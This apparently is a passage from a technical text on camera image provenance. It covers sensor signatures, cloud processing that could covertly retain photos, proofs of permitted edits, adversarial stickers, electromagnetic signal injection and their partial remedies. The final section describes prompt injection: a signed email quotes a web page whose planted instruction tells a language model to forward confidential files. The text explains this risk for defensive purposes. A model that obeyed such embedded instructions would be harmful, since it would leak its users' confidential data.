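The camera would have rejected Horshack's borrowed photo if the sensor had signed its own output and the camera had checked that signature before blending. In September 2026, Apple introduced a system that uses sensor signatures, called Apple Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro. In an optional mode, the main camera's sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, before they reach the phone's operating system. The phone's Secure Enclave signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the focal length. Apple also records which sensor belongs to which phone, which should stop someone from producing fakes by putting a genuine sensor in another device, according to Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works*.

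The system also provides better evidence of when someone took a photo. Canon warns that its signed capture times come from the camera's internal clock and may be wrong. An iPhone instead collects a signed timestamp from Apple about every 15 minutes and includes the latest one with the photo. It requests another after the capture, so the true time lies between the two.

Raw sensor values must be processed into a viewable picture. If the phone did this itself, someone who had taken over its software could alter the result. The phone therefore uploads the complete raw image to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's attested servers, which check the signatures, produce a JPEG and sign it.

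The drawback is that a cloud program must see the unencrypted photo. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small imitation of the system with two approved server programs. Both passed the same attestation checks and returned identical JPEGs for 27 photos, but one also stored a gradient from a neural network's first layer. This gradient is the input multiplied by a rate, so dividing by the rate recovered a 64 × 64-pixel version of each photo almost exactly.

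The stored gradient took up 48 kilobytes, exactly the size of that small picture in 32-bit numbers, so the program had in effect kept a copy of the picture multiplied by a constant. The test shows that an approved program could keep photos without changing the JPEG or failing attestation, but it provides no evidence about whether Apple does so. On the smallest file, the extra work took 4 milliseconds, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

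A vehicle can't wait for a cloud server to develop each frame, so *Signing Right Away* (2025) secures the connection between the sensor and the processor. The two chips first confirm each other's identity. The sensor then encrypts the image data and adds a message authentication code to every packet or frame, which defeats adapters that feed false video into the connection.

This should add little overhead. A 12-megapixel frame at 10 bits per pixel is 15 megabytes, so a 16-byte MAC adds about one part in a million. At 30 frames per second, encrypting the data would take about 3% of the capacity of one of the memory encryption engines described earlier. The MAC needs to include a frame counter, because an attacker could otherwise replay an old view of an empty road. Apple's timestamps are far too coarse to prevent this, since 15 minutes of such video contains 27,000 frames.

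A MAC is enough for the vehicle's own processor, but a newspaper or a court needs a signature. A signature can reveal which camera took a picture and so endanger the photographer. *The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026) proposes deriving a camera's key from tiny manufacturing differences in its sensor and hiding each camera in a group of more than 1,000. Ryan has so far demonstrated the design only on a Raspberry Pi (a small hobby computer) with a camera attached.

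### Proving that an edit was allowed

A reader can also verify some edits without trusting the editor or a cloud server. Cropping is the easiest to verify. The camera can divide a picture into tiles, hash each tile with its position and sign the list of hashes. Anyone who crops the picture along tile boundaries publishes the remaining tiles with the full signed list, and a reader can check the tiles against it. For a 12-megapixel picture in tiles of 64 × 64 pixels, the list is about 94 kilobytes.

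Other edits, such as shrinking or blurring, change the pixels inside each tile. *ZK-IMG* (2022) handles these with the zero-knowledge proofs described in the previous section. The editor can keep the original private while proving that it was signed and that a stated edit turns it into the published picture. A newspaper could blur a witness's face this way and still prove that the rest came from a real camera.

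Such proofs take a lot of computation because they must cover the whole original, even if the published picture is a small part of it. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025), which presents a signature that survives cropping, reports that *ZK-IMG* is slower and produces larger proofs. It adds that VerITAS, a later system for large images, needs significant computing power and bandwidth.

*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies the same technique to a photo's metadata. A photographer can prove that the recorded location is within a certain distance of a landmark without revealing the exact coordinates. However, the proof will still be valid if the camera recorded the wrong location because it received a false GPS signal.

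### Into the protected computation

The picture a neural network receives differs from the one the camera signed. A program first decodes the file and shrinks the image, for example to 224 × 224 pixels for a classifier. The camera's signature does not cover the new pixel values, so the user has to trust the program.

As with weights, that program should copy the file into a confidential virtual machine before checking it. It can then shrink the picture there and send the result to the GPU over the protected link described earlier. The attestation report identifies the program, so the user can find out whether it performs the check.

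### Valid signatures and wrong predictions

If a genuine camera photographs the stop sign with adversarial stickers, the photo passes all these checks, but the classifier still labels it a speed limit sign.

Photographing a screen causes a similar problem. Horshack's first fake was an ordinary photo of a graphic he had made, so he could have photographed the graphic with the signing camera instead of exploiting a flaw.

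An attacker can also alter the signal inside the sensor before it becomes data. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) studied this in charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which move each pixel's charge along a shared path before measuring it. Radio waves at the right frequency add a false charge on the way. If C is the charge from the scene, C_m the added charge and α the amplifier's gain, the sensor measures

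α × (C + C_m).

If the scene should produce a brightness of 40 and the interference adds 60, the sensor outputs 100 and cannot separate the two parts. A sensor with a signing key would sign the 100, because it signs only after turning the charge into a number.

The paper's attack signal is timed so that each step affects exactly one pixel. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) shows an example of what this precision allows: a white car that wasn't in the scene. Most cameras now use a different type of sensor, CMOS, in which the interference typically causes coloured stripes. The stripes are easier to notice, but they can still change the apparent colour of a traffic light.

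### Partial remedies

Comparing several sensors helps most against interference. Radio waves tuned to one camera are unlikely to create the same false car in a second camera of a different design, or in a laser scanner. Stickers are harder to detect by comparing cameras, because both cameras photograph them and adversarial patterns often work on more than one network. A map that lists a stop sign at that junction would be better evidence than another camera.

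Software can also check whether an image is physically plausible. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tests whether a camera photographed a three-dimensional subject or a flat screen. A real stop sign should pass this test with or without stickers on it. The signing licence costs $24.99 a year in the United States, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*.

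A detector can look for the stripes and noise that electromagnetic interference leaves in images. According to *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026), the main difficulty is making one detector work across different sensors and attack conditions.

The remaining option is to make the model itself harder to fool. The usual adversarial training may not help much against stickers, which change a small area by a large amount.

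### Signed text

A signature on an email or document shows which key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The operator of a language model can use this to decide whose requests the model should act on.

A valid signature doesn't show that the text is true or safe to act on. A supplier's signed email might quote a web page that contains an instruction to forward confidential files, or a thief might have sent the email from the supplier's account. The signature would be valid in both cases. In the first case, once the email is part of the prompt, the model receives the supplier's words and the planted instruction as one sequence of tokens.
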